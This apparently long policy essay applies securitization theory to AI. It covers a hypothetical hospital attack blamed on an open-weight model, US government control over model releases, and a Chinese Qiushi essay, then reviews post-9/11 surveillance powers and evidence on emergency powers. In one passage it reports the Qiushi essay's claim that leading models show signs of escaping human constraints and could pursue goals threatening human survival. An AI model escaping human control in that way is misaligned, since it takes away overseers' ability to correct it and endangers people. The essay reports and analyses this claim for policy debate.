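Open weights suit the second part of this plot unusually well because they cannot be withdrawn once released, as a closed model could be. The third part is harder to defend, because a ban on further downloads will not disarm anyone who already has a copy, and a sceptical senator can point this out. The president must then either settle for a partial remedy or ask for much broader powers.

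The enabling audience differs from one measure to another, as do the grounds on which Floyd would call the measure exceptional:

| Measure | Whose agreement matters most | Exceptional by Floyd's definition? |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecute the attackers and pay for hospital backups | Prosecutors, and Congress for the money | No, existing law and ordinary budgets suffice |
| Make it a crime to host the model | Congress | Yes, if lawmakers would accept the ban only because of the attack |
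| Apply existing export or emergency law to downloads | Officials, and judges if someone sues | Yes, an old power meets a new problem |
| Scan rented computers continuously for copies of the model | Congress and the cloud companies | Yes, if it requires new powers |

Floyd's definition covers more than emergency centralization. It would include a narrow hosting ban that judges can review, even though such a ban would move little authority to the president. Continuous scanning comes much closer to emergency centralization because it would let officials permanently monitor what people do with their computers.

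A senator who proposed such scanning a month before the attack would have seemed eccentric, but after the speech, colleagues who opposed it would have to explain why. Successful securitization makes such measures respectable to propose, even if the legislature never adopts them.

Some of the people with most to lose would find it hard to object. Activists who run models on their own laptops to avoid surveillance can hardly describe their work at a public hearing. Lene Hansen, a political scientist at the University of Copenhagen, has criticised the original theory for concentrating on what powerful people say, which can lead it to overlook people whose insecurity keeps them silent.

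### The same attack with doubtful attribution

In a second version of this case, the hospitals close and patients die as before, but the attackers have wiped the server. Investigators find traces of an open-weight model but cannot tell what it was used for. Independent researchers report that the malicious code closely resembles a tool that criminals were selling long before capable models existed. The hospitals had also not fixed a known flaw in their software.

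The president gives the same speech. In the scientific setting, respected experts offer a simpler explanation of the attack. The press puts pressure on hospital managers and software suppliers, while companies that build on open models tell Congress that a ban would hurt them without fixing the flaw. The emergency bill fails because too few senators support it. Congress may still pass strict rules on hospital software, and it may even accept that ransomware gangs are an emergency. The attempt to securitize open weights has failed, even though the attack happened and people died in this case too.

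Doubt does not always protect open models. The anthrax letters, for example, influenced the White House before anyone knew who had sent them. In the hospital case, the bill fails because a credible rival explanation reaches the enabling audience before the vote. If the experts needed six months to reach their conclusion, the law might already be in force. The president could also avoid the vote by using existing export or emergency law, and then doubts in Congress would matter much less than doubts among the officials and judges involved.

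### Gradual control in the United States

The hospital case resembles the original Copenhagen model, with a shock, a speech and a decision. In the August 2026 essay *Locked Down*, AI policy writer Anton Leicht describes a much less dramatic process. He argues that the US government is gaining control over AI through improvised interventions that it often half reverses. "But something usually sticks", he writes, so most episodes leave the government with slightly more control than before.

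Leicht divides the process into three stages, and he thought the United States was then in the first. Officials had little formal authority over model releases, so they told companies they wanted a say. The companies agreed, partly because they feared stricter measures and partly because their own products alarmed them. Officials stopped Anthropic from widening access under Project Glasswing, a restricted programme, and told OpenAI to temporarily hold back its GPT-5.6 models. Leicht says that when the administration felt left out, it overreacted by imposing export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5.

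In the middle stage, informal influence becomes formal procedure. Leicht points to Executive Order 14409, on AI and cybersecurity, which has the NSA decide which models fall under national security authorities. The order also sets up a nominally voluntary arrangement for the government to examine models before release. He expects the agency to discover that it can delay a model without forbidding it, for example by taking longer over its tests. The government would also tighten purchasing rules for open-weight models and quietly pressure the cloud companies that host them. In the last stage, which Leicht declines to describe in detail, the government would use existing laws to turn a private laboratory into something close to a government body.

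Leicht's best example of a partial reversal is that order. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, publicly fought the original version, but in Leicht's account he won only a short delay and a shorter government review of each model, leaving about four weeks. If opponents had removed the review altogether, the episode would have counted against Leicht's theory. A proper test of the theory would compare the rules before each intervention with those left after the reversal, but Leicht's essay gives examples rather than a full count.

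These events fit the Paris School better than the Copenhagen School. Leicht describes officials, agencies and companies gradually working out routines, with no single declaration that persuades the nation to accept an emergency. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, became involved because small banks were worried about cyberattacks. The main enabling audience in the essay is the AI industry, whose cooperation gives officials influence the law did not provide.

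Under Floyd's definition, officials who use export controls to take an AI model off the market are applying an existing security power to a new kind of problem. If they justify this by the model's danger, the securitization has succeeded, even though no public audience endorsed it. On a strict Copenhagen reading it has not succeeded, because a wider audience must accept that survival is at stake. Whether the United States has already securitized AI therefore depends on the definition, though most of what officials did is not in dispute.

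Leicht also weakens part of the argument about open weights. The dangers visible by August, including the Hugging Face breach, had come from closed models inside leading companies. If officials are extending their control anyway, a later attack with an open-weight model cannot be the cause of all the control that follows it. But routine measures could also make emergency control easier to impose later, because an agency that already examines every leading model has the staff, contacts and files to do much more the day after an attack.

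Leicht is less convincing when he calls the outcome inevitable. He admits that the US government failed to lock down encryption software in the 1990s, but thinks AI is easier to control because it depends on chips, large data centres and vulnerable investments. That is true of training a leading model, but a model that people have already downloaded is much more like encryption software, since it is a file that anyone can copy. Leicht expects governments to restrict open models for this reason, but they may not be able to control the copies.

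He thinks the process is dangerous and proposes ways to slow it, including outside evaluators and early legislation. He cites the PATRIOT Act, which Congress rushed through after the September 11 attacks, as a warning against waiting for a crisis.

### An alarm without an emergency in China

On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published a text much more alarming than most by American officials. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), Qing Yuan (青原, 2026) writes that leading models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and might even threaten human survival. The Chinese phrase for "intelligence explosion" is slightly ambiguous, and some readers take it to mean a looser "burst" of intelligence.

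Qing Yuan also mentions misuse. According to the essay, criminals used AI to automate attacks on water and power systems in several cities during 2026, and used open-source tools to mass-produce false content. The essay names none of the cities, so these claims are hard to check, and it does not say that open-weight models carried out the attacks. It also says that flaws in widely used open-source models harmed companies in dozens of countries, and that conflicting national rules on reporting such flaws delayed the repairs.

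The essay has several parts of a securitizing move. It appears in an authoritative journal and names a threat to humanity, the largest referent object available. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, an analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The same post notes that some may read the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change in party policy.

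The proposals that follow are much calmer. Qing Yuan wants firm safety limits, better monitoring and systems for responding to incidents, and insists that AI must remain under human control. But the essay proposes no emergency powers or pause in development. Qing Yuan wants international cooperation to begin with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and to build trust gradually. Qing Yuan even accuses unnamed countries of over-securitizing AI (泛安全化, literally "pan-securitization") and of using export controls to divide the world's AI industry, and says this distrust also holds back cooperation on sharing open-source technology.

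By the Copenhagen School's standards, the essay is at most half a securitizing move. It claims that survival may be at stake, but not that time has run out or that any rules should be broken. Its call for cooperation after this warning is closer to what Wæver recommends, though Qing Yuan also has an obvious interest in criticising American export controls.

On 27 November, Qiushi's website published a shorter version of the essay, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026). It keeps the warning about human survival but leaves out the proposals and the complaint about over-securitization, though it links to the full essay. A securitizing actor could easily quote the warning alone.

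The American and Chinese cases suggest that alarming language is a poor guide to how quickly control tightens. Officials in Washington used fairly technical arguments about cybersecurity to gain real influence over model releases, while the Chinese essay discussed human survival and recommended patience. This supports Bigo's emphasis on routine, but two cases cannot settle the matter, especially in such different political systems. The Chinese leadership already has extensive powers over companies and information, so it may have less need to persuade anyone that an emergency exists. Neither case followed a mass-casualty attack, and the Copenhagen model may still better describe the days after one, because leaders would then have a frightened audience and a reason to address it.

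### The objection that some dangers are real

Securitization theory can seem to treat every danger as a matter of how people talk about it. If a released model helps someone spread a lethal virus, people will die whether or not the president calls it an emergency. Critics from mainstream security studies have long complained that the Copenhagen School does not take threats to national security seriously enough.

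Securitization theory explains how people come to accept exceptional measures, which can happen whether or not the danger is real. It doesn't claim that a threat exists only because someone has declared it, so criticizing it on that ground is unfair. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, President Bush persuaded a majority of Americans that Saddam Hussein had usable weapons of mass destruction, but those weapons did not exist. Conversely, officials could have good evidence that a particular open-weight model gives amateurs substantial help with biological weapons and still fail to convince Congress before an attack.

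Facts can affect whether an audience accepts a claim of emergency, but they don't determine it. In the hospital case, a surviving log makes the president's claim much easier to defend, and the wiped server makes it easier to challenge. The theory provides no way to determine how much uplift the model gave the attackers, which a government needs to know before it can justify emergency measures. By Floyd's moral test, a ban based on a false account of the hospital attack would be wrong even if the president, Congress and most of the public sincerely believed it.

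## What the United States did after 11 September 2001

The response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, in which al-Qaeda hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people, is the nearest American precedent for the last two links of the argument, emergency framing and lasting powers. The government gained new powers within days and kept some of them for almost two decades. But the closest parallel in that period to a crackdown on published AI models was a proposal to control encryption software, which Congress never adopted.

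### From the attacks to a new department

Congress passed the Authorization for Use of Military Force on 14 September. It allowed the president to use "all necessary and appropriate force" against whoever he determined had carried out or aided the attacks, or had harboured those who did. The White House had asked for authority to use force to prevent any future terrorism, but Congress refused. Even so, the narrower text had no end date, and later presidents used it against groups that did not exist in 2001.

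The PATRIOT Act followed in October, while anthrax letters were arriving at Congress. It expanded wiretapping, searches of records, and information sharing between police and intelligence agencies. According to ProPublica's timeline of the bill, the House debated it for one hour under a procedure that requires a two-thirds majority. The procedure also bars floor amendments. President Bush signed the law on 26 October, 45 days after the attacks. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, which killed 168 people, the main counterterrorism law took just over a year. A speaker in the Senate debate, which GovInfo publishes, said the public deserved the greater speed.

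Bush authorised the most secretive measure on 4 October without a vote in Congress. It allowed the NSA to intercept some international calls and emails without a warrant and to collect records of Americans' communications in bulk. The administration bypassed the special court that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978 had created to approve surveillance of this kind, although the court's presiding judge and a few members of Congress knew about the programme. Bush renewed the authorisation every 30 to 45 days. The Justice Department later argued that Congress had implicitly approved the interceptions when it authorised military force.

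The Department of Homeland Security, which combined all or part of 22 agencies, came more than a year after the attacks.

| Measure | House vote | Senate vote | President's approval | Built-in end date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorization for Use of Military Force | 420–1 | 98–0 | 18 September 2001 | None |
| Secret surveillance programme | None | None | 4 October 2001 | 30 to 45 days, renewable by the president |
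| PATRIOT Act | 357–66 | 98–1 | 26 October 2001 | 31 December 2005, for much of the surveillance section |
| Homeland Security Act | 295–132 | 90–9 | 25 November 2002 | None |

This was emergency centralization, mostly through surveillance and unilateral action by the president. The nearest thing to nationalization was a November 2001 law that replaced private airport screeners with federal employees. Congress and the courts kept working throughout, but for several years they did little to stop the secret programme, largely because so few of their members knew about it.

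### Proposals that predated the attacks

Several of these measures had been proposed or used before the attacks. In early 2001 a national commission led by two former senators, Gary Hart and Warren Rudman, had recommended a homeland security agency, and a congressman had introduced a bill to create one. Bush resisted the idea for months after the attacks and endorsed it only in June 2002. The PATRIOT Act let intelligence investigators use "roving" wiretaps, which follow a person from phone to phone, but criminal investigators had been able to use them since 1986 (Liu, 2021, *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions*, Congressional Research Service).

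Russ Feingold of Wisconsin, the only senator to vote against the PATRIOT Act, said in 2006 that it had become a rallying cry for people who thought the government was "using a time of crisis to justify changes" it could not otherwise get (Feingold (2006), in *USA Patriot Terrorism Prevention Reauthorization Act of 2005*). The suspicion is reasonable, but a proposal that predates a crisis can still be right. Before the attacks, the Hart-Rudman commission had warned that Americans were likely to die on American soil in a large attack.

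Other measures responded to specific failures. In August 2001 the FBI had detained Zacarias Moussaoui, whom it suspected of planning an attack with an airliner. To search his laptop under FISA, it had to link him to a foreign power. It thought it could not, so it did not apply to the FISA court. In 2004 Congress removed that requirement for foreigners engaged in international terrorism who seemed to be acting alone. Critics argued that an ordinary criminal warrant might have been enough to search the laptop. Liu notes that by September 2009 the Justice Department had not used this "lone wolf" power, but Congress kept extending it for another decade.

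### Section 215 before anyone knew what it was for

Section 215 of the PATRIOT Act has the best-documented history of all the powers granted in 2001. It amended a 1998 law under which the FBI could seek FISA court orders for records from four kinds of business: common carriers, hotels and similar lodgings, storage companies and vehicle rental firms. The FBI had to give specific facts showing reason to believe that the records concerned a foreign power or its agent. Section 215 removed both limits, so the FBI could seek "any tangible things" from anyone and had only to state that it wanted them for an authorised investigation.

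Feingold tried to narrow the provision in 2001, but the Senate rejected his amendments (Feingold, 2005). Librarians objected so strongly that people began to call it the "library provision", though the text did not mention libraries. The librarians were right that the wording was very broad, but the provision's most important use was to collect telephone records.

The NSA was already collecting those records in bulk under the president's secret authorisation. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program* (2014) explains how the programme moved from one legal basis to the other. The Board is an independent executive-branch agency that reviews counterterrorism measures.

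On 16 December 2005 the *New York Times* revealed the warrantless interception of calls and emails. The Senate was debating the renewal of the PATRIOT Act that day, and Senator Russ Feingold raised the story on the floor (*Statement of U.S. Senator Russ Feingold*, 2005). A motion to end debate failed, so Congress had to pass a short extension. The *Times* had not discovered the bulk collection of phone records, but the telephone companies that supplied them grew nervous, and reporters at *USA Today* were investigating. Government lawyers began seeking a court order to compel the companies to cooperate.

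They chose Section 215. In March 2006 Congress renewed it and added what appeared to be a new restriction, requiring the FBI to show reasonable grounds to believe that the records were "relevant" to an investigation. The government's plan to use the provision to collect records of nearly everyone's calls did not come up in the public debate. Two months later, the government told the FISA court that all the records were relevant because its method of finding terrorists worked only if it had all of them. Judge Malcolm Howard approved the application on 24 May in a ten-page order that did not explain the legal reasoning, and the collection continued without a break.

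Congress had tightened the law, and the executive then used it to authorise a programme far larger than anything the public debate had considered. Until August 2013, no judge had written an opinion explaining why Section 215 allowed this.

### How the telephone programme worked

Each day the companies sent the NSA records showing which numbers had called each other, when, and for how long, but not what people said. The NSA kept the records for five years. To search them, an analyst needed a "seed", a number that a designated official reasonably suspected of being linked to terrorism. The analyst could then see every number in contact with the seed, every number in contact with those, and so on for three "hops".

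Three hops can cover a great many people. Suppose that every number has been in contact with 100 others and that none of the contacts overlap. One seed would then lead to:

100 + 10,000 + 1,000,000 = 1,010,100 numbers

People's contacts overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but a single well-founded suspicion could still expose the calling habits of a very large number of innocent people.

The court's rules did not work as intended. In January 2009 the Justice Department learned that an automated system had been checking incoming phone records against a list of nearly 18,000 numbers, of which officials had approved fewer than 2,000. The NSA said it had thought the rules covered only records already in its archive. Judge Reggie Walton wrote that this explanation "strains credulity", and for a time he required the NSA to get the court's approval for each number it searched. But he let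 the collection continue, partly because the government repeatedly told him it was vital to national security.

The Board found no evidence of deliberate abuse. It attributed the violations to the programme's size and complexity, and the NSA's director admitted that no single person had fully understood how the system worked. Officials had broken the rules every day for more than two years without the supervising judges knowing.

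### What the Board found

Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked documents about the programme to the *Guardian*, which published its first article on 5 June 2013. The intelligence agencies defended their surveillance with a list of 54 counterterrorism successes, 12 of which involved Section 215. The Board examined all 12 using classified material and sorted them by the kind of help the phone records had provided. Some cases fell into more than one group:

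| What the phone records did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Added or confirmed details about known suspects or plots | 7 |
| Indicated that a foreign suspect or plot had no American link | 5 |
| Supplied leads quickly in an urgent investigation | 4 |
| Arguably helped to identify an unknown suspect | 1 |
| Revealed that a known suspect had entered the country | 0 |
| Directly helped to discover a plot | 0 |
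| Directly helped to disrupt a plot | 0 |

The one unknown suspect had sent money to a foreign terrorist organisation and was not planning an attack. The Board thought the FBI might have found him anyway. It did not find "a single instance involving a threat to the United States" in which the programme had made a concrete difference to an investigation.

The agencies had chosen these 12 cases, which probably made the programme look more effective than it was. The Board acknowledged that intelligence work is cumulative and that a useful tool may never stop an attack on its own. But it reasoned that a programme covering almost every American had to achieve something that narrower requests for records could not. It also concluded, by three votes to two, that Section 215 did not authorise the programme.

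By then the NSA had been collecting the records for about twelve years. The public could not have judged whether the programme was useful, because it did not know the programme existed. The judges who did know had relied on the government's own statements about its value.

### What the sunset clause did and did not achieve

A sunset clause ends a law or power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Section 215 was originally due to expire on 31 December 2005, a little over four years after Bush signed the PATRIOT Act. Congress extended it at least eight times, sometimes for only a few months, and it finally lapsed on 15 March 2020, after more than 18 years.

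The Congressional Research Service's *Government Collection of Private Information* (2015) reports that Congress made most of the temporary powers permanent, mainly in the 2006 renewal, so they did not need repeated renewals. The Department of Justice put the share of the House that voted for the 2006 renewal at 58 per cent, compared with more than four-fifths for the original law.

The clause could not end the secret programme, because the president claimed the authority to run it without Congress. His own authorisations expired every few weeks, but he wanted them and also decided whether to renew them. In 2009 the inspectors general of several agencies concluded that the programme had become less a temporary response to the attacks and "more a permanent surveillance tool".

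Snowden's leaks made the deadlines much more useful. Two years later, in May 2015, a federal appeals court ruled that Section 215 did not permit bulk collection. The provision was due to expire on 1 June, so members of Congress who wanted to keep it had to bargain with those who wanted changes. It lapsed for a day, and then Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act by 338 votes to 88 in the House and 67 to 32 in the Senate.

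The new law required the government to base each request on something specific, such as a person, an account or a device. The government could no longer ask for all the records of a telephone company or an entire state. The companies kept the records, and in terrorism investigations the government could trace contacts two steps from the starting point instead of three. Bulk collection under Section 215 ended that November.

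The narrower programme also failed. In 2018 the NSA announced that it had received records it was not entitled to and had to delete three years' worth. By March 2019 newspapers were reporting that the agency might abandon the programme. In March 2020 the House voted to renew Section 215 with a ban on this kind of collection, but the House and Senate never agreed on a final text. The law on business records went back to its October 2001 wording, which covered four kinds of business and set a stricter test.

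Even this reversal was incomplete, because an exception in the law kept the old powers available for investigations that had begun before the deadline and for offences committed before it. The Department of Justice confirmed in a letter that the government read the exception this way. An investigation of a long-lived terrorist group can stay open for years, so the government may be able to use an expired power long after it officially ended.

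Section 702 of FISA, a related power enacted in 2008, allowed the government to collect foreigners' communications inside the United States, including their messages with Americans, without a court order for each target. It gave a legal basis to surveillance that had grown out of the secret programme. In June 2026, 19 House Republicans joined 199 Democrats in blocking an extension, according to Free Press' *House Blocks Extension of Section 702 Spying Powers* (2026), and the section expired the next day.

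The surveillance continued. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that existing court orders remain in force until they expire. It also describes a letter in which two senior Republican senators, days before the deadline, urged the administration to draft an executive order to fill the gap if necessary. Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026) reported that collection could continue until 17 March 2027 and that leading Democrats on the intelligence committees wanted to renew the law before the newly elected Congress took office.

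Democratic support had collapsed after President Trump chose a loyalist with a background in mortgage regulation to temporarily lead the intelligence agencies. Distrust of the person holding the power did more to end it than any judgment that the danger had passed. That is some comfort to people who fear permanent emergency powers, but it also means a trusted president may find such powers easier to keep.

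### The encryption proposal that failed

On 13 September 2001 Judd Gregg, a Republican senator from New Hampshire, called for a worldwide ban on encryption products that did not give governments access. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Gregg wanted investigators to be able to obtain keys under court supervision.

This proposal also predated the attacks. In 1997 a House committee approved a bill to ban encryption products without a "backdoor", as Zeus News' *Congress Mulls Stiff Crypto Laws* recounts, but it never became law. Louis Freeh, then the FBI's director, told senators in 1998 that Osama bin Laden and others were learning to use encryption. In a second speech on 19 September, *How to Address the Threat That Confronts Us Today*, Gregg (2001) said that the FBI had described encryption to his committee as its biggest concern "time after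 time, for 4 years".

Gregg never introduced a bill, and in mid-October his spokesman told a reporter that the senator had "no intention" of doing so (McCullagh, 2001, *Senator Backs Off Backdoors*). Section 222 of the PATRIOT Act ruled out any additional technical obligations on communications providers, according to the official summary in Voteview's *Key Vote 107th Congress > Senate > Vote 313*. Strong encryption remained legal in the weeks when Congress was most willing to expand surveillance.

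There are several possible explanations, and Gregg's office does not seem to have given one publicly. Industry did object to his plan. On 4 October CCIA (2001), a trade association for computer and communications companies, wrote to Gregg that the plan would undo important reforms and impose unprecedented controls on technology. The Clinton administration had made those reforms only in 2000, when it relaxed most export controls on encryption. The companies and privacy groups that had successfully campaigned for them were still organised and knew the arguments.

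But the letter cannot be the whole explanation. According to a note attached to an online copy of the Congressional Record's *H.R. 2500* (2001), Gregg's office had already denied on 18 September, the day before his second speech, that it had plans for a bill. He may have been testing support for an idea he did not expect to become law.

There were also strong technical objections. Privacy advocates told Gregg that a central store of keys would attract hackers (Krebs, 2001, *Techies Urge Senator To Drop Encryption Key Plan*). Gregg acknowledged that companies all over the world made encryption products, and proposed making compliance a condition of selling in the American market. That would have put pressure on commercial firms, but not on a volunteer who gave software away or a terrorist who already had a copy.

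The evidence that encryption had mattered was also weak. Gregg thought the hijackers had probably used it, but investigators did not show that it had helped them escape detection. Other measures passed despite weak evidence, however. The 2001 law gave the FBI far wider access to business records, although no one had proved that the old limits had allowed the attacks to happen.

The most important difference was probably that the administration asked Congress for wider access to records but not for encryption controls. Widening access to records needed only a few lines in an existing law, while Gregg's plan needed a new regulatory system, the cooperation of foreign governments and the redesign of many products. His plan would also have imposed obvious costs on a rich industry, whereas the people affected by Section 215 did not know they were affected. A president determined to control encryption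 might still have overcome the opposition, at least for a while.

The victory for encryption was only partial. The government had failed to get a public mandate, but it pursued part of the same goal in secret. Snowden's documents revealed in 2013 that the NSA had been working to weaken encryption standards and products, and had sought help from some of the companies that made them.

### Would an open-weight model be treated like al-Qaeda or like encryption?

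Al-Qaeda had leaders, bank accounts and training camps in Afghanistan, whose Taliban government sheltered it, so the United States could direct much of its anger and military effort there. People who blamed a published model would have no equivalent target. If the attackers were foreign, a president could still bomb them, but copies of the model would remain in circulation. Pressure to do something about the model itself would therefore fall largely on domestic users, the websites that host it and the companies that rent out computers.

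In this respect a published model is closer to encryption software. The experience of 2001 suggests that even a terrible attack does not guarantee a ban on such a technology, particularly if many businesses depend on it and nobody can show that the attackers needed it. The companies that signed the 2026 letter in favour of open models could take the role that the software industry had in 2001.

They would have a harder job, because AI companies have different interests. In 2001 almost every large technology company wanted strong encryption to remain legal. A developer that sells access to a closed model could gain customers if the government restricted its free competitors. The administration might also oppose them from the start. Bush's officials left encryption alone, but American officials in 2026 have already sought influence over the release of AI models.

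In 2001, anyone with a home computer could use strong encryption, whereas the largest AI models need expensive chips even to run. Officials could pressure the few companies that design those chips or rent them out, much as Gregg had hoped to pressure software makers. This leverage would weaken as smaller models improved, because people can run them on computers they already own.

For its telephone programme, the NSA needed to approach only the small number of companies that held Americans' records. Those companies supplied the records in secret for years, and when they became worried about the legal risk, the government obtained court orders compelling them to continue. Officials who wanted to know who was running a particular model on rented computers could start with a similarly short list of companies, and the customers might not find out.

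The size of the attack also matters. The death toll of September 2001 was about 60 times the Belfer researchers' casualty threshold for a major AI-enabled attack. The Oklahoma City bombing is closer in scale to many of the AI-enabled attacks people now fear. It led to a law that took a year to pass and left out several of the surveillance powers President Clinton had requested, some of which Congress granted in 2001. An attack on that scale, blamed on an open-weight model, could likewise lead to a long debate and a limited law. The response to an engineered pandemic could be much stronger.

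## Whether emergency powers usually last: evidence from other crises

The powers that the United States took after 11 September 2001 are famous partly because many of them lasted. Emergencies that end on schedule are mostly forgotten, so a list of well-known cases makes permanence look more common than it is. In *Returning to the Status Quo Ante?*, the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt (2024) avoided this problem by examining 850 states of emergency around the world. A state of emergency is a formal declaration that usually shifts power from the legislature and the courts to the executive and lets it restrict some rights. They measured how long countries took to regain their earlier civil liberties and quality of institutions. A fair share did so very quickly, but in some others the return was very slow and may never have happened in practice. Recovery took longer where the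 constitution gave the executive more emergency power.

### The ratchet effect

The best-known theory of why powers outlast a crisis comes from the economist Robert Higgs, in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), a history of American government in the twentieth century. A ratchet is a wheel that turns freely one way and catches when it turns back. In Higgs's model, government goes through five stages:

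1. Before the crisis, it grows at its normal rate.
2. When the crisis begins, it expands rapidly.
3. It stays near its peak while the crisis continues.
4. It shrinks when the crisis ends, but only part of the way.
5. Normal growth resumes from a higher level than government would have reached without the crisis.

The First World War shows how uneven the fourth stage can be. The federal government took control of the railways in December 1917 and gave them back in March 1920, which freed it from the burden of running an industry. But Congress did not repeal the wartime Trading with the Enemy Act, which took no effort to keep, and Franklin Roosevelt used it in March 1933 to close the country's banks.

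Higgs argues that in a crisis the public demands action, and officials prefer commands to taxes because commands hide the cost. Afterwards, new agencies and the groups that benefit from them resist cuts, and court rulings that upheld the emergency measures remain as precedents. Most important, in his view, people get used to a larger government. The Mercatus Center, a research centre sympathetic to Higgs, stresses that in his theory a crisis alone is not enough to make government permanently larger, because prevailing ideas can also limit its growth.

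Critics reply that government would have grown anyway. Higgs's first chapter covers the main rival explanations, including modernization, the demand for public goods and the welfare state. Sweden stayed out of both world wars and still built a larger state, relative to its economy, than the United States. In a blog discussion hosted by the economist Bryan Caplan (2014), one commenter argued that government returns to its old trend after a war unless a change in the monetary system lets it grow without raising taxes. Another replied that wars may cause such monetary changes. Higgs complained in the same discussion that it had little to do with his claims.

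A ratchet is difficult to measure because nobody can observe what would have happened without the crisis. Suppose public spending is 20 per cent of the economy before a war, 40 per cent at its height and 26 per cent ten years later. The war seems to have added six percentage points. But if spending would have reached 25 per cent without the war, the war added only one.

This criticism is weaker when applied to a legal power than to total spending. An ageing population can explain a larger pension budget, but not why, in the month after an attack, police gained a particular right to search homes.

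### Emergencies and democratic decline

Lührmann and Rooney (2020), in *Autocratization by Decree*, compared sixty democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that democracies were 75 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. In an earlier version, described in Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019), they estimated 59 per cent after allowing for factors such as economic development and inequality. They used ratings from more than 3,000 country experts to identify 54 episodes of serious decline. Democracy eventually collapsed in 86 per cent of the episodes that coincided with a state of emergency.

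The 75 per cent is a relative increase. If a democracy normally has a 2 per cent chance of starting to decline in a given year, an increase of that size would raise it to 3.5 per cent. Most emergencies would still pass without a democratic decline.

Turkey is Lührmann and Rooney's main example. After a failed coup in July 2016, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan declared an emergency that let him issue decrees with the force of law. His government jailed more than 40,000 people, dismissed more than 140,000 from their jobs and shut 1,500 civil groups. But Erdoğan had pressured judges and journalists for years before the coup, so Turkish democracy might have declined even without the emergency, though probably more slowly.

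Turkey thus illustrates a selection problem that affects the whole comparison: governments already inclined to seize power may also declare more emergencies. Imagine 100 democracies. Twenty have leaders who want to seize power, and half of those countries will decline whatever happens. Each of the other 80 has a one-in-ten chance of decline. If ten countries in each group declare an emergency, the expected results are:

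| | Countries | Expected declines | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency declared | 20 | 5 + 1 = 6 | 30% |
| No emergency | 80 | 5 + 7 = 12 | 15% |

In this example, emergencies have no effect on the risk, although they appear to double it. Adjusting for income and inequality would not remove the error, because neither measures a leader's intentions.

Natural disasters partly avoid the problem because leaders can't cause them. Peltz's *The abuse of emergency provisions* studied consolidated democracies from 1973 to 2018 and found that democracy tended to decline after emergencies over man-made domestic events but not after those over natural disasters. This suggests that declaring an emergency does little harm by itself in a well-established democracy. The difference could arise because ambitious leaders choose political crises to declare emergencies, or because a human enemy gives any government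 a better reason to keep its powers. In either case, an attack blamed on an AI model would belong to the more dangerous category.

### What happens when constitutions grant more power

Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021), in *Emergencies*, used natural disasters to test whether emergency powers do what their drafters intended. They scored each constitution from 0 to 1 on what the executive gains in an emergency: the power to dissolve parliament, suspend rights, seize property and censor the media. Their largest sample had 1,511 yearly observations from 122 countries between 1990 and 2011. A simplified form of their equation is:

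log(deaths) = a + b × log(people affected) + c × emergency powers + other factors

Bjørnskov and Voigt estimated c at +0.81, whereas it would be negative if the powers helped governments save lives. A country whose score was one standard deviation (0.18 points) higher therefore had about 16 per cent more deaths from a disaster that affected the same number of people. Their preferred explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to extend their power.

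The evidence does not fully support that explanation. Bjørnskov and Voigt could not detect any difference in the effect between years with a declared emergency and years without one, although those estimates were imprecise. Countries that write sweeping powers into their constitutions may simply be worse governed in other ways. Bjørnskov and Voigt also report that rights suffer more where emergencies are easy to declare, but their interaction estimates for two human rights indexes are not statistically significant.

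Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022), in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, judged 115 of 853 emergency declarations unlawful, or about 13 per cent. They counted emergencies that the government declared improperly, used to exceed its constitutional powers, or kept in force past the maximum term. They found that autocracies broke the rules more often than democracies, and that unlawful emergencies were more likely after political turmoil than after natural disasters. Emergencies that needed the approval of a second parliamentary chamber were also more likely to be unconstitutional.

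Terrorism is a closer comparison to an attack using an open-weight model. In *When Does Terror Induce a State of Emergency?*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2020) studied 79 countries with Western-style constitutions. They found that more attacks made a declaration of emergency more likely and that repression generally rose substantially afterwards. Countries already under an emergency were also more likely to suffer further attacks. The emergency may have provoked them, or governments may have declared emergencies where they had reason to expect more violence.

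Formal emergency powers may not be the main way crises expand government control. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2025), in *Much Ado about Nothing?*, concluded that attacks, not counterterrorism laws or constitutional limits, drive government responses. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession*, an essay in the University of Chicago Law Review, considers three routes from terrorism to democratic decline and tentatively ranks emergency powers below the growth of the security apparatus and the damage that fear does to politics. A country could therefore fully comply with a well-designed constitution after an attack and still end up with much more surveillance.

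### Public willingness to trade liberty for security

Fear makes people more willing to give up rights, but the effect depends on whether they trust the government. *Civil Liberties vs. Security* (Davis and Silver, 2004) reports a survey of Americans taken in the weeks after the September 2001 attacks. Respondents chose between a statement favouring liberty and one favouring security on subjects such as wiretapping and detention without charge. The more threatened they felt, the less they supported civil liberties. People who distrusted the government were less willing to trade liberty for security, however threatened they felt.

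In the same survey data, frightened people who always trusted the government chose liberty on about half the questions, while people who felt safe and never trusted it did so on around 70 per cent. African Americans were much less willing than white or Latino respondents to give up liberties, perhaps because of their long struggle for rights. Liberals were normally more protective of liberties than conservatives, but moved towards the conservative position when they felt a strong threat.

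The September 11 attacks temporarily produced both fear and trust in government. The share of Americans who trusted the government rose above 60 per cent, roughly twice the level of that spring, and the Independent Institute notes that it had fallen back to about 30 per cent by late 2004. Much of the fall came by December 2001. People who felt that the country was under threat tended to support civil liberties less, but this correlation weakened from −0.24 in late 2001 to −0.13 two years later.

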